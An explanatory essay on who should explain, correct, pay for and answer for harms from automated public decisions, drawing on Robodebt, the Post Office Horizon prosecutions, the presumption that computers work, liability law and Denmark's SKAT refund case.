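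Suppose a senior official at a benefit agency approves a fraud model bought from a software company. The model flags an honest claimant, a reviewer upholds the flag, and the claimant loses two months' income. The claimant could reasonably expect something different from the official, the company and the reviewer.

| | Explain | Correct | Pay | Take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Why she upheld the flag | This claim, if she has the authority | Normally nothing | If she was careless with the time and evidence she had |
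| Agency | The decision, and the software's part in it | This claim and others like it | Arrears and compensation | If its targets or workloads made careful review impossible |
| Provider | How the model works and where it fails | The model | Under its contract with the agency, or as damages | If it hid faults or exaggerated the model's accuracy |
| Approving official | Why the agency was right to use the model | The policy, if necessary by ending it | Normally nothing | If she ignored warnings or never asked for evidence |

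The agency should normally pay for the harm, because it is the only party the claimant deals with and it can try to recover the money from the provider afterwards. It can pay before anyone has settled who was at fault, which takes longer to decide fairly because it depends on what each person knew and could have done. An agency that thinks only about blame may discipline the reviewer and leave the claimant without her money.

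### A named person in charge

One common answer is to make a named person responsible for every decision, as China's highest court does with judges. If nobody is named, everyone involved can blame the software. People tend to take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result, and the person affected by the decision knows where to complain.

Whether the named person deserves the responsibility depends on how much control she has. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", mainly with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind.

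- *Tracking.* The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and know that others may rightly hold her responsible for the results.

The system here includes staff and procedures as well as software. A fraud system meets the tracking condition if payments stop when there is good evidence of fraud and resume when the claimant gives an innocent explanation. It fails that condition if payments stop whenever someone changes address, even if an employee signs every order. The system meets the tracing condition if, for example, the manager who set the flagging threshold knows how often the flags are wrong and that she will answer for the errors.

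Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, which is the main difference from the legal test of meaningful human involvement. An official who never opens a claimant's file might still satisfy the tracing condition. Approving flags doesn't satisfy it if the reviewer doesn't understand the model. The theory therefore supports naming someone with knowledge and power, often the official who approved the system. It is less helpful for dividing responsibility, because one well-informed person can meet the tracing condition even if a dozen others contributed to the error.

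### Scapegoats and many hands

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, had only a few minutes to work out what was wrong. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed a system that gave them control just when the speed readings had failed. A fraud reviewer with three minutes for each case is in a similar position, and because her name is on the refusal, the file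 will show it as her decision.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the opposite difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that none of them seems responsible for the result. In the benefit agency, an engineer may have trained the model on bad records, a manager may have cut the time for reviews, and the reviewer may have missed a payslip. Each can truthfully say that the claimant would have kept her income if someone else had done their job properly. This is a poor defence, because several people can be responsible for the same harm, but it makes it tempting to blame the last person in the chain.

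An agency can tell whether a reviewer is at fault or a scapegoat by asking how careful colleagues would have done in the same conditions. Suppose it adds 100 flags it knows are wrong to each of ten reviewers' queues. Nine reviewers uphold about 40 each, and the tenth upholds 80. The tenth should answer for the extra 40 or so. The errors common to all ten probably come from the model, the workload or the training, so the managers who chose those should answer for them. If all ten upheld 80, disciplining any one of them would be scapegoating.

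This comparison would miss a reviewer who realises that the whole system is faulty and keeps quiet. She shares the responsibility if she had a safe way to report the fault. Once she reports it, most of the responsibility for continuing to use the system passes to whoever received the warning, so the agency should keep a record of such reports. Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight would also require the approving official to show in advance that the reviews work, which would make it harder for that official to blame the reviewers later.

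### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong mainly because of decisions officials made before any claimant's file existed. According to the summary of the Royal Commission's final report, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the social services minister put it forward for the 2015 budget. It began that year as a pilot and covered supposed overpayments from 2010–11 onward.

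Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the department compared their reports with annual income figures from the tax office. To make the comparison, it used income averaging, dividing each person's annual income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.

Suppose a man was out of work for the first half of the year and truthfully reported no income, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the second half. Averaging his annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights would make it look as if he had earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. If his benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar he earned above A$100 a fortnight, he would seem to owe A$5,850, although he owed nothing.

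Robodebt's income averaging worked only for people with steady earnings. Students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the royal commission.

Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for pay records. By late 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week telling people to explain discrepancies online. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the software used the average. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that debt notices then went out without human oversight.

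A government normally has to prove that someone owes it money. Under Robodebt, welfare recipients had to disprove their alleged debts, sometimes with payslips from firms that had closed years earlier. Unlike the department, they had no legal power to demand records from employers.

The unlawful debts totalled A$1.73 billion and affected more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. One of them, Felicity de Somerville, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning. The royal commission also heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

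Officials were warned repeatedly. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The department could comply with each decision by correcting one person's debt and leave the rule in place for everyone else. By not appealing, it also avoided a higher court ruling that would have applied more widely.

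In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and later that month the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

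### Why a reviewer would not have saved Robodebt

The human checks that critics often say Robodebt lacked would not have stopped the debt in the example if the reviewer had followed the department's rule. She would have correctly confirmed that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, that the man had reported no income and that he hadn't sent payslips. The mistake was to treat an average as proof of what he earned in a particular fortnight, which the law didn't allow. Staff applied averages by hand in the early stages of the scheme, and those debts were just as unlawful.

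More time and training would have helped only if the reviewer had also been free to reject the rule. Insisting on real pay records before raising a debt would have prevented the error, but the reviewer would then have been replacing the department's method rather than reviewing its results. Tribunal members had the authority to test the rule against the law and did, but the department kept using it. A right to a human decision would therefore have done little for most victims unless the department also had a duty to act on the decision-makers' findings.

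### What followed for officials and victims

The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC declined to investigate in 2024, but reconsidered after its inspector criticised how it had reached that decision. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* sets out the findings, published in March 2026.

Two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had in 2017 intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The other four, who had not been corrupt, included former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had put the scheme forward as social services minister. The royal commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry, a finding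 he rejected.

The NACC didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It could compel witnesses to answer, but their key admissions aren't admissible at a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses get this protection because they are forced to talk. An inquiry that is good at explaining what happened can therefore make it harder to punish anyone for it. Most people would probably accept that trade-off if the inquiry stopped a scheme early, but it is less attractive years after the harm.

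The victims' class action led to a settlement in 2020 that was nominally worth A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid. SBS reports that the royal commission advised against a separate compensation scheme, which it considered too complex, and recommended higher welfare payments instead. Higher payments do not help victims who have since left the benefit system. In September 2025, after evidence of what officials had known strengthened the victims' case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

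### The Post Office prosecutions

Robodebt issued debts with little human involvement, but people made every decision in Britain's Post Office scandal. Auditors visited the branches, investigators questioned suspects, lawyers decided to prosecute, and judges and juries convicted, all relying on the same faulty accounts.

The state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, across its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up shortfalls with their own money. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, some paid, and others faced charges of theft, fraud or false accounting.

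The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions from 1999 to 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a roughly sevenfold rise in the annual rate. Someone looking at the whole series could have asked whether so many subpostmasters had suddenly become thieves, but the figures were also consistent with the belief that better software was catching crimes that had previously gone undetected.

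Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked several times for more information about Horizon. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others. Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* quotes the court as saying that the defendants "were inevitably unable to discharge that improper burden" of explaining the losses. The court added that each conviction had seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable. The Post Office was in effect using its past successes in court as evidence that the software was reliable, although those successes had depended on trusting it.

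The subpostmasters proved the faults in a civil case against the Post Office in December 2019. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office had spent more than £100 million trying to stop them. The 555 claimants settled for about £58 million, most of which went on the costs of bringing the case.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024. The statute left out cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing them. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office is contesting three appeals over older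 software, even though its chairman has told MPs that legislation should overturn such convictions.

Taxpayers have funded most of the compensation for Horizon victims. By 30 September 2026, victims had received about £1,731 million, or roughly £120,000 for each of just over 14,000 claimants on average, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Fujitsu acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute in 2024, but a moral obligation is not legally binding. Police were still conducting a criminal investigation in 2026, more than 15 years after Misra's trial.

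### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office also wanted the repeal, because prosecutions might otherwise fail on technical grounds. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission was wrong to base its recommendation on simple devices for testing drivers'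 breath.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant rebuts the presumption by showing the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold as low. But even to meet it, a subpostmaster needed error logs and reports from other branches, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. To get these records she had to give a reason to doubt Horizon, which was hard to do without them.

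The presumption also doesn't account for how prosecutors select cases. In a hypothetical example, 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software gets 99.99% of the 144,000 yearly balances right. If its errors all appear as missing money, it creates about 14 false shortfalls a year. If six subpostmasters a year steal, about 70% of the shortfalls are false, so a court that relied on the software's overall accuracy would convict mostly innocent people.

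The Ministry of Justice, in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and notes that no change to the presumption that software works can stop someone from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption gives prosecutors a reason not to look for faults in software, which they would have to do if they needed to prove that it works. The ministry accepts that reform would put more of the onus on whoever supplies the evidence.

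A return to section 69 could set too strict a test, because nobody can prove that every operation of a complex program is correct. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, proposes three levels of scrutiny and would move the burden of proof to the prosecution. Before relying on software against a defendant, prosecutors should at least disclose the known bugs, the error logs and the names of everyone who could alter the data.

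The ministry's consultation, which ran from January to April 2025, would limit any reform to evidence that software generates. This includes evidence from accounting programs and automated fraud detection, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. The reform ought therefore to cover a similarity score from a face search, but it would not cover doorbell footage of a burglar.

Progress on changing the legal presumption on computer evidence has been slow. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that four peers proposed an amendment on computer evidence in February 2026. The presumption was still in place on 10 March, when one peer called it an "absurdity", according to Hansard. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the matter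 to its "logical conclusion".

### Legal claims and their gaps

Judicial review lets a court decide whether a public body acted lawfully. Claimants can use it to challenge the rule behind thousands of decisions, which is what Robodebt's victims needed. But courts rarely award damages in these cases, claimants in England normally have three months to start one, and judicial review doesn't cover banks. An agency can also try to end a case by giving in to the one person who sued. The Australian government cancelled a woman's debt after she began an early test case against Robodebt, which delayed a ruling for everyone else.

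A negligence claim can provide damages if the agency owed the person a duty of care. In *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*, Qian (2026) argues that welfare agencies should owe this duty when they design and run algorithms. Qian draws on Dorset Yacht, a 1970 English case in which young offenders escaped from officers who were supervising them poorly and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords, then the highest court, treated the choice to run an open institution as a policy matter, but supervising the boys as an operational one that required reasonable care. By analogy, a court might decline to review a government's decision to look for overpayments but examine whether it took care over the formula it used to find them.

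Qian also relies on Dutton, a 1970s case about a council's inspection of a building's foundations, to argue that design is part of operation. That support is weak because the House of Lords overruled Dutton in 1990. English courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, the kind most benefit claimants suffer. The Robodebt class action could have tested the argument in Australia, but it settled without a ruling on negligence.

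Data protection law allows claims for both financial loss and distress. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the organisation that controls the data must compensate anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. This helps a claimant who can't find out who made the mistake, but she still has to show a breach, and a wrong decision isn't always one. The EU's highest court has ruled that she must also prove damage. In the UK, the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Lloyd v Google made it very hard to claim for millions of people at once without proving what each of them suffered, and few people will sue alone over a loss of, say, £200.

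In the United States, judges and prosecutors have absolute immunity from damages for their core work, which covers a judge who relies on a faulty risk score. Most other officials have qualified immunity, which ended the claims against the remaining officials in the MiDAS case. A city is liable for violating constitutional rights only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, and federal courts generally can't award damages against a state. Robert Williams got new rules and a payment from Detroit in a settlement, but a settlement requires the defendant's agreement.

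An agency may be able to recover its costs from the provider under their contract. However, software contracts often cap the provider's liability, and the person affected by the decision isn't a party to them. She may not be able to prove that the software was defective if the provider protects it as a trade secret, as Northpointe did with the software that produced Eric Loomis's risk score. An organization can also use a contract against the affected person, as the Post Office did when it demanded under its contracts that subpostmasters repay money that had never been missing.

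The revised EU Product Liability Directive partly addresses this problem for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, courts can also presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely.

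The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted personal data. It doesn't cover financial loss, discrimination or loss of liberty on their own. A claimant who developed diagnosed depression because defective software accused her of fraud might have a case against its maker, but she would have none if her only loss was two months' rent. An agency that built the model for its own use would probably avoid liability too, because the directive covers products supplied commercially.

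In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including discrimination claims. If a claimant proved that someone had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national rules on fault still apply, and they differ from country to country.

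### When nobody relied on the claim

An agency without real human review can also lose its own legal protection. Between 2012 and 2015, Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid out about DKK12.1 billion (£1.4 billion) on more than 4,000 applications for dividend tax refunds. The applications came from trades that made it unclear who owned shares when a dividend fell due. None of the applications was valid under Danish law.

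SKAT sued in London, arguing that false statements in the applications had tricked it into paying. It lost in October 2025. According to the judge's press summary, *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (Commercial Court, 2025), some defendants had been dishonest in various ways, but SKAT hadn't proved the deceit it alleged. This was mainly because the alleged statements hadn't misled SKAT, whose controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent".

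*Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, explains the result in terms of automation. An employee processed the applications, but her job didn't require her to consider whether the statements in them were true, so she hadn't relied on those statements. Under English law, a computer system can rely on a statement if its designers built it to pay only on the basis that the statement was true. For instance, a program might withhold payment until applicants confirm that they owned the shares. SKAT produced no evidence that anyone had designed its system that way.

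Dechert goes too far when it tells clients that an inadequate automated system will be "fatal" to this kind of claim. The official summary doesn't mention automation, and it says that a victim's failure to spot a fraud is no defence. SKAT lost because it couldn't show that the statements had affected whether it paid, not just because it was careless. It would have had the same difficulty if a clerk had approved every form by hand without reading it.

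Checking the applications properly would have been cheap compared with the loss. At half a day each, about 4,170 applications would have taken one person less than ten years, or four people less than three. A reviewer with the authority to ask for proof of ownership could have refused every one, because SKAT did not have to pay any of them.

Danish courts have convicted several of the defendants, and a New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against others. The Court of Appeal in London will hear SKAT's appeal against the ruling in March 2027. If the ruling stands, an organisation suing people for deceiving it will have to show that an employee actually considered their statements, or have records showing that its system was built to depend on those statements being true.
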